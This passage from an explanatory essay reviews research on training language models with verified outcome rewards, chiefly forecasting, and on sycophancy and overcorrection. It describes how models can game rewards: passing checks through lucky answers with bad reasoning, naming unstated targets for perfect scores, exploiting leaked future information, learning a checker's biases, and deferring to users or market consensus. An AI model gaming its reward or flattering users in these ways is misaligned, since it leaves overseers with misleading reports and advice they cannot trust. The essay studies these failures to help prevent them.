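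Ye and colleagues also measured separately how much the trained model gained from finding better evidence and from drawing better conclusions from it. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had several models forecast from each set. Using the trained model's articles lowered Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the measured gain therefore came from drawing better conclusions from the evidence.

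A model can learn from the same event several times, because the evidence changes between forecast dates even though the result is the same. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the full version (lower is better). The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and 0.017 for those made within three days. Early forecasts are harder, and they are also the ones for which good advice would be most useful to a boss.

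Another model that learned to search did less well than its headline result suggests. In *Do Your Own Research*, also from October 2026, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a small open model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 more. They report that it beat every frontier model tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

The difference of 0.002 is too small to show that the trained model forecasts better. With 265 questions, it would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-question differences between the two models' scores were below about 0.017. On one question, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by a certain date, the models forecast 20% and 35%. He didn't, so their scores on that question differed by about 0.08. Afifi and colleagues call the result a near-tie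 and give no confidence interval. Both models scored worse than they would have by forecasting 50% on every question.

They had also decided in advance to analyze separately 104 questions where the crowd was undecided, with a market price between 30% and 70%. The trained model scored 0.274 and Opus 0.281. This gap is bigger, but it too has no confidence interval, and it comes from fewer questions. The trained model's leads over the other three models, of 0.021 to 0.045, are more promising but have the same weakness. The crowd scored 0.232, so even its undecided prices were more accurate than the forecasts the models made after doing research.

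Training reduced this model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to almost 100%. The model answered more often because of the reward, which was 0.55 for declining to answer and always 0.75 for giving a probability of 50%. A developer who wants a model to say when it has nothing useful to add would need a different reward.

When Afifi and colleagues gave the models the market price, all of the models' forecasts moved close to it and none reliably beat it. If the price reflects more information than the model has, an honest forecast should be close to the price, so this shift need not be conformity. Adding the price improved the trained model's score by about 0.04, several times the largest training effect they measured. An outcome reward can therefore produce an adviser that almost always agrees with the consensus, and on questions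 like these the adviser would usually be right to agree.

### How the algorithm can spoil a sound reward

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if training follows its scores. Standard GRPO distorts them by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the model's sampled forecasts would get similar scores after one outcome and very different scores after another, the division magnifies the training updates from the first outcome and shrinks those from the second.

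Ye and colleagues worked out the effect for large groups of answers. Write *q*ₖ for the probability of outcome *k* on the model's evidence, and *σ*ₖ for the standard deviation of the scores that its sampled forecasts would get if *k* happened. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, training pushes the forecast for *k* towards:

target = (*q*ₖ / *σ*ₖ) / (sum of *q*ⱼ / *σ*ⱼ over all outcomes *j*)

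Suppose an event is 70% likely, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Then 0.7 / 0.1 is 7 and 0.3 / 0.2 is 1.5, so the training step pushes the model towards 7 / (7 + 1.5), or about 82%, even though the expected reward is still highest at 70%.

The four forecasts in the table above show the same problem. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so the target is 87%. Dividing by these standard deviations gives the honest forecast of 70% an average advantage of −0.03 and the boldest forecast, 90%, an average advantage of +0.38. Training therefore discourages the honest forecast slightly and reinforces the boldest one most.

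With two outcomes, the distortion feeds on itself. If the sampled forecasts lie close to some probability *p*, the standard deviation of their Brier scores is proportional to 1 − *p* when the event happens and to *p* when it doesn't. Putting these into the formula gives a simple rule:

odds of the target = odds on the evidence × odds of the current forecast

A model that forecasts 70% when the evidence supports 70% therefore has a target of 84%. Once it forecasts 84%, the target rises to 93%. Whenever the evidence makes an event more likely than not, the target is higher than the forecast until the forecast reaches 100%. When the evidence makes an event unlikely, the forecast falls toward zero in the same way. The logarithmic score gives the same targets, so changing the scoring rule wouldn't help.

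Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found this problem for events with two outcomes. They trained models to predict random results, using the logarithmic score as the reward. GRPO made the models highly overconfident, while two other training methods, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated. They traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

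Turtel and colleagues saw the same thing with real events. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Many of the forecasts after standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. For example, on whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning described the probability as "almost zero", but its forecast was 0.000.

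In the most careful test, Ye and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the program divided by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Invalid answers, with / without (of 3,188) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 / 3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 / 13 |

Invalid answers got the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the gap in the first row. They can't explain the gap in the second row, which is just as large even though both models gave very few invalid answers. The difference was still statistically significant on the questions that both models answered properly. Training with the division also hurt performance overall, since both models trained this way scored worse than the original model's 0.731.

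The division did not significantly change how often the outcome the models rated most likely was correct. A developer who tracked only the share of correct answers would have missed the damage, though a boss who relies on the probabilities would have noticed it. In these runs the formula made the models too confident, but with more than two outcomes it can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes.

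Developers can avoid the problem by leaving out the division. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average doesn't change the direction of the average training step and only shortens it, by one sixteenth when there are 16 answers. Turtel and colleagues warn that training may become less stable without the division, and their model sometimes mixed Chinese into English answers or wrote nonsense. In the ablation, however, the model without the division gave far fewer invalid answers under the Brier reward than the model with it, so training can produce honest probabilities without becoming unstable.

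### Passing the check without being right

A check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is easier in forecasting than in other kinds of reinforcement learning for a model to earn rewards without learning to reason well. A bad argument rarely leads to the exact answer to a maths problem, but on a yes-or-no question with even odds it picks the right side half the time. When it does, GRPO reinforces the bad argument along with the answer. This is a serious weakness in an adviser whose boss reads its reasons as well as its forecast.

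A forecast can get a good Brier score even if the text before it is gibberish, and the nonsense that Turtel and colleagues saw is an extreme case of this. They responded with an automatic scorer that penalized gibberish, stray foreign-language passages and missing explanations, and could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. This reduced the nonsense, but it also made the reward depend partly on a judge's opinion again, because the bonus goes to an explanation that looks good, whether or not it has anything to do with the forecast.

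A model can easily exploit a proper scoring rule if it chooses what to be scored on. Suppose a model must name the winner of an election and say how confident it is, and its reward is the negative Brier score of that confidence. It could name someone who isn't standing, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score every time. OpenForecaster, an earlier method that Ye and colleagues reproduced, prevents this by adding 2 to the reward whenever the answer is correct. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, a model that states its true confidence then expects a reward of 2*q* − *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *q* + *q*². This rises with *q*, so the model does best to name the likeliest winner and state its true confidence.

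Past events create another shortcut, because the material may already contain the answer. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and the data already include a result in June, the answer is almost certainly yes, since a "no" normally can't be recorded until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. A model that runs its own searches could also learn to look for articles published after the forecast date. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed search results and passages with later dates, and had another language model check what was left. A model that uses a leak these filters miss will earn high rewards, so training would encourage it to look for more.

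The check may also be wrong. *Future-as-Label* uses a language model to decide whether each event happened, and argues that this model's mistakes only add noise because it never sees the forecasts. That is true if the mistakes are unpredictable. But if the checking model tends to answer "no" whenever the press ignored an event, the forecasting model can learn to predict those answers rather than what happened, just as Prendergast's worker learned to predict his boss's opinion. *Future-as-Label* discards uncertain cases, but this helps only when the checking model marks them as uncertain.

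### Does a model defer less where nobody checks?

Most advice is never checked as clearly as an election forecast or a maths answer. Outcome rewards would be far more useful if training a model on checkable questions also made it more honest on other questions.

Some skills carry over between checkable tasks. The model in *Future-as-Label* trained only on machine-written questions but improved even more on human-written ones from Metaculus. Bereket and Leskovec found that a model trained only on problems with definite answers predicted uncertain results in a biology task better than chance. OpenForecaster, however, trains models on articles selected for them. When Ye and colleagues gave the resulting model a search tool, it searched less than the untrained model did and scored slightly worse on Forecast-Dojo (0.765 against 0.731), although it did better on another benchmark.

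It is less certain that the benefits of this training carry over to sycophancy. The best evidence comes from models that developers published after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every stage in three families of open models. In two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the last stage was verifiable-reward training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses just before and just after that stage.

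| Test | OLMo 3, before → after | Tülu 3, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 81.8 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8 → 67.9 | 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Protects the user's self-image in personal advice | 87.9 → 86.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

Five of the six figures rose. Most of the changes are too small to mean much, but OLMo 3's 11.7-point rise in agreement with users' opinions is large. The second test is especially relevant because half its questions were school maths problems, which a program can easily check. If verified rewards taught models to stand by correct answers, the models should have improved on this test, but neither did.

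This is still weak evidence that verifiable rewards cause sycophancy. No comparison model was trained for equally long on something else, and only two model families had this training stage. The result for objections counts only answers that were correct at first. A model that has just learned to solve harder problems may give more low-confidence correct answers, which it may abandon easily after an objection.

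There is also some evidence in the other direction. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of 17 models by Jiseung Hong and colleagues (2025). In that comparison, models optimised for reasoning were better at resisting users' mistaken views, and developers often train such models on checkable problems. But the models compared were finished products that differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the verified rewards were the reason.

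Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that training on approval may add little to the problem. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers, and by the end of that stage, the models in the study already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on people's preferences. Training on preferences raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. If this is typical, replacing raters with verified outcomes would leave most of the sycophancy, because the model has already learned it from text.

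That finding may not be typical, because the three families learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a larger model during that kind of reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to give flattering feedback and to change its answers to suit the user, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend. The two findings are consistent if models pick up sycophancy from text and strong pressure for approval then amplifies it, as Shapira and colleagues' formula would predict.

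Yao and colleagues explain why a fall in sycophancy after verified training could be misleading. The model might switch answers less often because it holds them more firmly, even if users' claims still move it just as much. They measured these two effects separately in 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a user's claim always makes the suggested answer four times as likely relative to the model's own. If the model starts with a probability of 80% for its own answer and 10% for the suggested one, the ratio between them falls from 8 to 2 and the model keeps its answer. If it starts with 50% and 20%, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 0.6 and the model switches.

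Training on checked maths problems could make a model more confident in its maths, and so less likely to change its answer when a user disagrees, even if it gave the user's opinion as much weight as before. It would then be just as easy to sway on questions it was unsure about, such as what a plant will cost. A test of whether honesty carries over should therefore compare questions on which the model was equally confident before and after training.

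A model may abandon an answer when a user objects, even if it was confident in that answer. Yao and colleagues found that models gave weight to claims in the prompt even before they were trained as assistants, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. This may be sensible, just as an honest analyst gives some weight to his boss's view. But after training as assistants, models became much more likely to abandon an answer when a user simply objected. When the user also named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers about as often as doubtful ones, whereas an adviser who was weighing evidence would give up the doubtful ones more often.

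Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether rewarding a model for verified answers makes it defer less on questions whose answers aren't checked. A good test would train two copies of the same model for equally long, one on checked answers and the other on raters' approval, and then compare how much each defers on questions that neither reward covered. The forecasting studies would be a natural starting point, but they report accuracy and calibration, not how the models respond to a user with a strong opinion.

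One reason to expect little effect on deference is that GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it can discourage deference only if some of those answers defer more than others. A typical maths problem or forecasting question doesn't mention what the user believes, so the model has no user opinion to defer to. To penalize deference directly, a developer would have to add a user's mistaken opinion to a question with a known answer.

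## Training AI systems to disagree

Developers can train an AI system to challenge its users by rewarding disagreement directly. It is easy to train a model to disagree, but much harder to train it to disagree only when the user is wrong. A fair test therefore has to count both the false claims the model accepts and the true claims it rejects.

Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 80 are true. A model that rejects every claim scores 100% on a test of only the false claims but 20% on the full set, while a model that accepts every claim scores 0% and 80%. With this mix, if training makes a model reject one more percentage point of the true claims, that cancels a four-point gain on the false ones. Researchers call excessive rejection *overcorrection*, and a measure that covers only false claims, like the one Shapira and colleagues use, can't detect it.

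### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The simplest way to discourage agreement is to subtract something from the reward whenever the model agrees. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract if the aim is for RLHF to leave the model no more sycophantic than before. When the user is wrong, the corrected reward is *r* − *λA*, where *A* is 1 if the answer endorses her mistake and 0 if it doesn't. As before, *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the averages of exp(*βr*) over agreeing and correcting answers. The smallest penalty that works is:

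*λ* = (1/*β*) log(*M*₁ / *M*₀)

If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 for endorsing a mistake and 0 for correcting it raised the endorsement rate from 30% to 54%. The formula gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward and returns the rate to 30%.

Average rewards are a poor guide to the size of the penalty. In the earlier example where a tenth of the agreeing answers were absurd, agreement had the lower average reward, yet the formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at *β* = 1 and 0.35 at *β* = 2.

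The penalty makes all agreeing answers less likely by the same factor, so it changes only the balance between agreement and correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the original, the one trained with this penalty would be closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. That is a good reason to hope it would keep most of the helpfulness that RLHF adds. But they haven't trained a model this way, so how much helpfulness would be lost is unknown.

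The correction also removes at most the sycophancy that RLHF added. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, nearly all the sycophancy was there before RLHF. A developer could set a larger penalty, but it would still apply only when the user is wrong, and the developer would have to know in which prompts that is the case.

Penalising all agreement would avoid that requirement, but it would also make the model disagree more often with users who are right. Suppose the user is right, the model agrees with her 90% of the time, and the rest of the reward treats agreeing and disagreeing equally. A penalty of 1 for agreeing, with *β* = 1, lowers agreement to 77%.

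The developer also needs an automatic way to detect agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity. They trained it on answers labelled as sycophantic or not, then subtracted its score from the reward. They weighted the score so that it typically varied three quarters as much as the reward. They used the corrected reward for best-of-*N* sampling, with *N* up to 32.

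In one test, the model commented on each of 300 poems without knowing the user's opinion, again after she said she really liked the poem, and again after she said she really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were most positive. As the number of sampled answers grew, the user's opinion affected the comments more under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one.

A poem has no verified quality, though, so this test can't detect overcorrection. A model that ignored its user completely or condemned every poem would get a perfect score. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with general performance for later work. Shapira and colleagues add that training may teach a model to exploit a detector's mistakes. For example, it could avoid saying that it agrees and still support the user through its choice of facts.

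### Rewarding correct answers under pressure

If a question has a known answer, a developer can train a model to disagree without an agreement detector. The user states a mistaken opinion, and the developer rewards the model for answering correctly anyway. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters on two kinds of exchange. In one, the user responds to a correct answer by saying she doesn't think it's right and asking whether the model is sure. In the other, the user's question contains a false claim.

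The SMART method starts by collecting examples of reasoning. A search program builds a tree of possible reasoning steps and tries more branches where the model is less certain how to continue. A complete line of reasoning earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each step also earns a *progress reward*, equal to how much it reduces the uncertainty, or entropy, of the distribution over possible answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these examples, using both rewards.

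The progress reward doesn't by itself favour the truth. A step that takes the model from an even split between two answers to 90% confidence in one of them lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, whether that answer is right or wrong. Only the reward for the final answer depends on whether that answer is right.

Beigi and colleagues also tested for overcorrection. They took 1,000 cases in which a model's first answer was wrong, added a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Without user pressure, the original model correctly answered 57.8% of the questions in the first column and 56.7% of those in the second.

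| Version of the model | Right after the user objects | Right despite the user's false claim | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2% | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Original, told to think step by step | 14.8% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuned on examples of contradicting false claims | Not tested | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 45.2% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 59.6% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

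GRPO rewarded the model only for its final answer, so these results show that an outcome reward can reduce deference when the user's mistake is part of the question. But GRPO also seems to have made the model reject more correct suggestions. The GRPO-trained model accepted only half of them, compared with 73% for the original model when told to think step by step. The table lacks a figure for the original model without that instruction, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

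Combining the last two columns shows when the trade is worthwhile. Compared with the step-by-step version, GRPO gained 29.5 points on false claims and lost 23.1 on correct suggestions, so it does better only if the user is right less than 56% of the time. For the other two models, LLaMA2 and Mistral, the break-even points are 46% and 47%. The break-even point for the fine-tuned version of Qwen is lower still, at 35%, even though it was right about three times as often as the step-by-step version when the user made a false claim.

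These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because the acceptance test used only questions the model had initially answered wrong. Resistance to changing an answer does no harm when the answer is right and the user agrees with it.

SMART largely avoided the trade-off. Its versions of Qwen and Mistral accepted more correct suggestions than the step-by-step versions did, and its version of LLaMA2 accepted slightly fewer (72.1% against 75.2%). The reward doesn't obviously explain this. As Beigi and colleagues describe the training exchanges, the user is always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer after an objection would receive the full reward for correctness.

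They credit better reasoning instead. The Qwen results give this some support, because SMART's version was right slightly more often after an objection (59.6%) than the original model was without one (57.8%). It couldn't have achieved that just by keeping the original model's answers. But the difference is small, and a developer shouldn't count on better reasoning to offset one-sided training.

Including exchanges in which the user is right would be more reliable. If half the objections in training were justified, a model that never changed its answer would be wrong in half the exchanges, and one that always gave way would abandon a correct answer in the other half. To earn more reward than either, a model would have to tell good objections from bad ones.

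Training also taught the models to resist particular forms of pressure. The original LLaMA2 was right 12.4% of the time after the standard objection, and GRPO raised this to 36.6%. When the researchers changed the objection to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", the GRPO version's accuracy fell to 16.7%. The SMART version's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 38.9%, keeping much more of its improvement. After training only on objections, the SMART version was right 35.2% of the time when a question contained a false claim, compared with 14.2% for the GRPO version.

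SMART modestly reduced general ability. The LLaMA2 and Qwen versions lost 0.6 to 2.9 points on standard tests of coding, general knowledge and arithmetic. All three models are small and old by current standards, so the results don't show how much the strongest systems defer or how much they would overcorrect.

### Rewarding correct answers that are rare

The training method GRPO compares a model's answers to the same question with one another, so a developer can also give extra reward to a correct answer that differs from the rest. This bonus encourages the model to depart from its own usual answers rather than from the opinion of a user or rater. If a model usually contradicted its users, the bonus could reward it for agreeing with them.

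He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tried this on formal proofs, which a computer can check completely. They found that ordinary GRPO almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely. The trained model solved more problems in a few attempts than the original did, but it did worse when each model had hundreds of attempts. Their alternative reward is:

reward = *R* × [1 − 0.25 × (*G* − rank) / *G*]

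*R* is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, and *G* is the number of attempts. The rank runs from 1 (the attempt the model was most likely to write) to *G* (the least likely). With 32 attempts, a valid proof earns about 0.76 if it is the most likely attempt and 1 if it is the least likely. An invalid proof earns 0 regardless of its rank.

All the valid attempts prove the same theorem, so the bonus rewards an unusual method rather than an unusual conclusion. On an uncertain yes-or-no question, this bonus would encourage misreporting, as the dissent bonus discussed earlier would. With these numbers, the model would earn more reward on average by giving its less usual answer, even if it assigned its usual one a 56% chance of being right.

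The rarity bonus accounted for only part of the improvement over ordinary GRPO. Of 9,600 training problems, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the bonus solved 8,065. That version also made two updates on each batch of attempts instead of one, and had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. With those two changes and no bonus, the model solved 8,008. The bonus improved results when the model had many attempts but made them slightly worse when it had one or two.

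Later methods look for unusual strategies instead of improbable text. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a larger language model group eight attempts at a problem by basic approach. The training program then divides each attempt's GRPO advantage by *f*^*α*, where *f* is the size of its group and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With *α* = 0.5, a correct solution in a group of four counts half as much as one that no other attempt resembles.

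Hu and colleagues tested this on maths, physics and medicine. They measured the chance of getting at least one correct answer, averaged over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts. On AIME, a maths contest, one of their models averaged 30.2% before training, 27.3% after ordinary GRPO and 33.5% with the rarity weights. The method made little difference on medical cases, where the three figures were 68.2%, 68.6% and 69.0%.

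The formula also divides the penalties for wrong answers. If four attempts make the same error in the same way, each receives only half its normal penalty. This would be a serious flaw in training against sycophancy, where the most common mistake is often the one the developer wants to remove.

Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, leave the penalties for wrong answers unchanged and redistribute credit among correct ones. If four of seven correct attempts use one method, two use a second and one uses a third, GRPO gives the three methods total credit in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. With Cao and colleagues' setting, the ratio is about 2.7 : 2.3 : 2.0. A further adjustment then raises the credit of every correct attempt relative to wrong ones, so the extra credit for rarer methods may not explain all of the improvement.

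Identifying methods by 27 kinds of textual cue, such as "Case 1" or "substitute", adds about 6% to training time, compared with 62% when a second language model does the sorting. But a model could make an ordinary solution look rare by dividing it into unnecessary cases. The solution would still have to be correct, so the harm would be limited to rewarding variety that isn't there.

On 200 very hard maths questions, the average score over budgets of up to 128 attempts was 22.3% for ordinary GRPO, 23.1% for the cue method and 24.4% for Cao and colleagues' version of Hu and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues mostly trained each version once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. It reduces the size of updates on questions the model already mostly gets right, so that training doesn't keep strengthening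 common solutions at the expense of rare ones.

A bonus for variety can also disappear inside GRPO, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Suppose that a program samples two answers and adds a bonus for how different they are. Each differs from the other by the same amount, so both get the same bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. With *K* answers, GRPO keeps this fraction of such a bonus:

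(*K* − 2) / [2(*K* − 1)]

This is one third with four answers and three sevenths with eight, and it is always below one half. The methods of Hu and Cao avoid this cancellation by changing the advantages after the subtraction.

Gao and colleagues used opinion surveys to demonstrate the problem. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the range of answers people in each country had given, using a reward that penalised repeated answers. With two samples per question, the GRPO training algorithm instead pushed the model towards each country's most popular answer, and the model's squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they credited each answer with its effect on the reward for the whole group of samples, the error fell to 0.08. A developer who adds a bonus for variety without checking how the algorithm handles it may therefore train a model to follow the majority.

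Rarity bonuses do little to stop a model from deferring to a user. Plain GRPO already reinforces a correct answer most strongly when it is the only one in the group, as in the earlier example of one right answer in 32. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point. So when only one sample corrects a user's mistake, GRPO favours it, and a rule that redistributes credit among correct answers has no other correct answer to take credit from.

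The proof and problem-solving experiments included no users with opinions, so they didn't measure whether models accept false claims or reject true ones. Their gains also come mainly when a model makes many attempts and needs only one to succeed. That is useful when a proof checker can identify the successful attempt, but the boss in the plant example couldn't tell which of 256 cost estimates was right.

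### Assigning one agent to dissent

Another way to get disagreement is to put several AI agents in a team and tell one of them to oppose the others. If the team has an odd number of members and decides by majority vote, an agent that always votes against the majority of the others can never change the result with its own vote. The others are even in number, so any majority among them leads by at least two votes. The dissenter can affect the answer only by persuading other agents to change their votes.

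Suppose an assigned dissenter has two colleagues, each independently right 70% of the time. The colleagues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If the dissenter's arguments sometimes make both of them switch, the team becomes more accurate only if they are more than 5.4 times as likely to switch when both are wrong as when both are right. If the colleagues are copies of one model that always agree, they are right 70% of the time and wrong 30%, and the required ratio falls to 2.3. An assigned dissenter is therefore more likely to help a team of copies.

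An objection alone is unlikely to meet either standard. Colleagues who know that the dissenter has orders to object learn nothing from the objection itself, and should respond only to the dissenter's arguments. Models don't reliably distinguish between the two. The original Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 13.2% after a user objected without giving a reason. An agent told to object to everything could do similar damage to its team. None of the training studies above tested a model in a team, so they don't show whether training against user pressure would prevent this.

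An outcome reward encourages justified disagreement if the users in the training conversations are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If they are always wrong, or if the developer penalises all agreement, a model can score well by always disagreeing, so the reward may produce only the appearance of independent judgement. A rarity bonus rewards correct answers reached in unusual ways, whether or not those answers contradict anyone.

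## When the truth arrives late

An outcome reward works only if somebody learns the outcome in time to use it. In the plant example, *resolution*, the moment when the true answer becomes known, comes three years after the advice. The delay causes four separate problems:

- *Missing lessons.* A developer who wants a model to learn to estimate plant costs can't reward today's estimates until the plants are finished.
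- *Interim judgement.* The boss has to set the analyst's bonus in December, long before she can check his figure.
- *Luck.* A flood may push the plant over budget and make a careless pessimist look wise.
- *Unseen alternatives.* If the analyst's warning persuades the boss not to build, nobody will ever learn what the plant would have cost.

Faster answers would help with the first two problems, but much less with luck and not at all with unseen alternatives.

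### Learning from the questions that resolve first

A person will work for a reward three years away, but he values it less. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, a $10,000 bonus due in three years is worth about $7,500 to him today. When the bonus follows a proper scoring rule, discounting shrinks every possible payment by the same fraction, so his best report stays the same. The firm can restore the full incentive by promising $13,300 instead.

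GRPO changes a model only after a program has scored its answers, so the model learns nothing from a question until it is resolved, however large the eventual reward. Turtel and colleagues contrast forecasting, which has "sparse, lagged supervision", with the tasks developers usually choose for this kind of training, where a program can check an answer at once.

Developers therefore favour questions that resolve quickly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. It trains models on live events, using only questions expected to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given date will be 84–85°F. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues) used questions that took from days to several weeks to resolve.

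Choosing questions by how quickly they resolve can also distort the answers. Suppose a developer asks whether each of 1,000 plants will go over budget during three years of construction, and 400 do, at a steady rate. After one year, about 133 questions have resolved, all as "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until the plant is finished. A model trained on those 133 would learn that all plants go over budget. The developer can avoid this by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, but that means waiting the full three years.

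Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill learned on one kind of question carries over to another. Han and colleagues trained their models only on yes-or-no questions, and the models also improved on a test that included multiple-choice and numerical ones. The training on several dates that Ye and colleagues used, described earlier, helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed. The benefit can therefore extend to forecasts made a few weeks ahead, but none of these studies tested questions that take years to resolve.

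Slow questions may also need different skills. A model can answer the Dallas question well by finding the latest weather forecast, but nobody publishes a comparable forecast for the cost of one company's plant. Lee and colleagues point out that the events too recent for a model to know about all come from one short period, so a model that learned to predict economic indicators in a boom may do badly in a downturn. Construction that takes three years could span both. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that training on questions in date order still doesn't reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead.

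Training on questions that resolve quickly might even teach a model to defer. Han and colleagues let their models read prediction markets, whose prices are often very accurate a day before an event, so a model could earn good rewards by repeating them. When a question takes a long time to resolve and has no market, the nearest substitute may be the user's opinion. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained this way would repeat that opinion.

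### Judging the adviser before the outcome

The analyst's boss has to decide whether to keep or promote him before she knows how his advice turned out, and her opinion of his report will influence her decision. Write *L* for what dissent costs him at that review and *G* for what honesty would add to his accuracy bonus if the outcome were known at once. If each year of delay leaves him with a fraction *k* of the bonus's value, dissent pays after *T* years only if:

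*G* × *k*ᵀ > *L*

Suppose dissent costs him $10,000 in expected pay because his boss becomes less likely to promote him, and honesty is worth $20,000 in accuracy bonus if paid immediately. He discounts the future at 10% a year, and each year there is a 15% chance that he leaves and forfeits the bonus, so each year of delay multiplies its value by *k* = 0.85 / 1.1, or about 0.77. With a two-year delay, honesty is worth $11,900 to him and he dissents. With a three-year delay, it is worth $9,200 and he agrees with his boss. The break-even delay is about 2.7 years.

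The firm could increase the bonus, but for a three-year question *G* would have to be at least 2.2 times *L*. A simpler fix is to pay the bonus even to people who have left. This raises *k* to 0.91 and the break-even delay to 7.3 years. It also stops a boss who dislikes a dissenter from cancelling the dissenter's bonus by firing him.

Most advisers can also compromise. In the earlier example, the analyst's honest estimate was $8 million, and the report that best matched his boss's opinion was $6 million. If his pay depends equally on the squared distance from her opinion and the squared distance from the real cost, he reports $7 million when both payments come at once. If the accuracy payment comes three years later, with the same *k*, he reports $6.6 million. The delay moves his report towards his boss's opinion even though the accuracy rule hasn't changed.

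AI developers face the same problem when they have to decide whether to release or replace a model before its long-range forecasts resolve. In the meantime, some developers grade the model's research against a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) argues that rubrics give prompt feedback that people can interpret, while outcome rewards come late and can reward a lucky guess or punish a well-supported forecast. UniPat AI uses rubrics to train its forecasting system, Echo, on live questions.

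But scoring with a rubric again depends on a judge's opinion. *Future-as-Label* warns that a language model acting as judge reassesses the same information the forecaster had and can pass on its own biases. How much harm this does depends on the criteria. A model can satisfy "looked for similar past projects" whatever it then forecasts, but "reached a plausible conclusion" encourages it to guess what the judge finds plausible. A developer can check whether forecasts that met a criterion were more accurate, but only on questions that have resolved, most of which are short-term.

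### How little one outcome shows

Once the plant is finished, the boss has only one result, which is weak evidence of the analyst's skill. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be right 60% of the time when he contradicts his colleagues or 55% of the time, like a typical dissenting analyst. If he is right about the plant, the chance that his rate is 60% rises from 50% to only 52%.

She can calculate how long a record she would need. A common standard is a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. If she already knows the 55% figure, the number of resolved cases is:

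*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) / (0.60 − 0.55)]² ≈ 770

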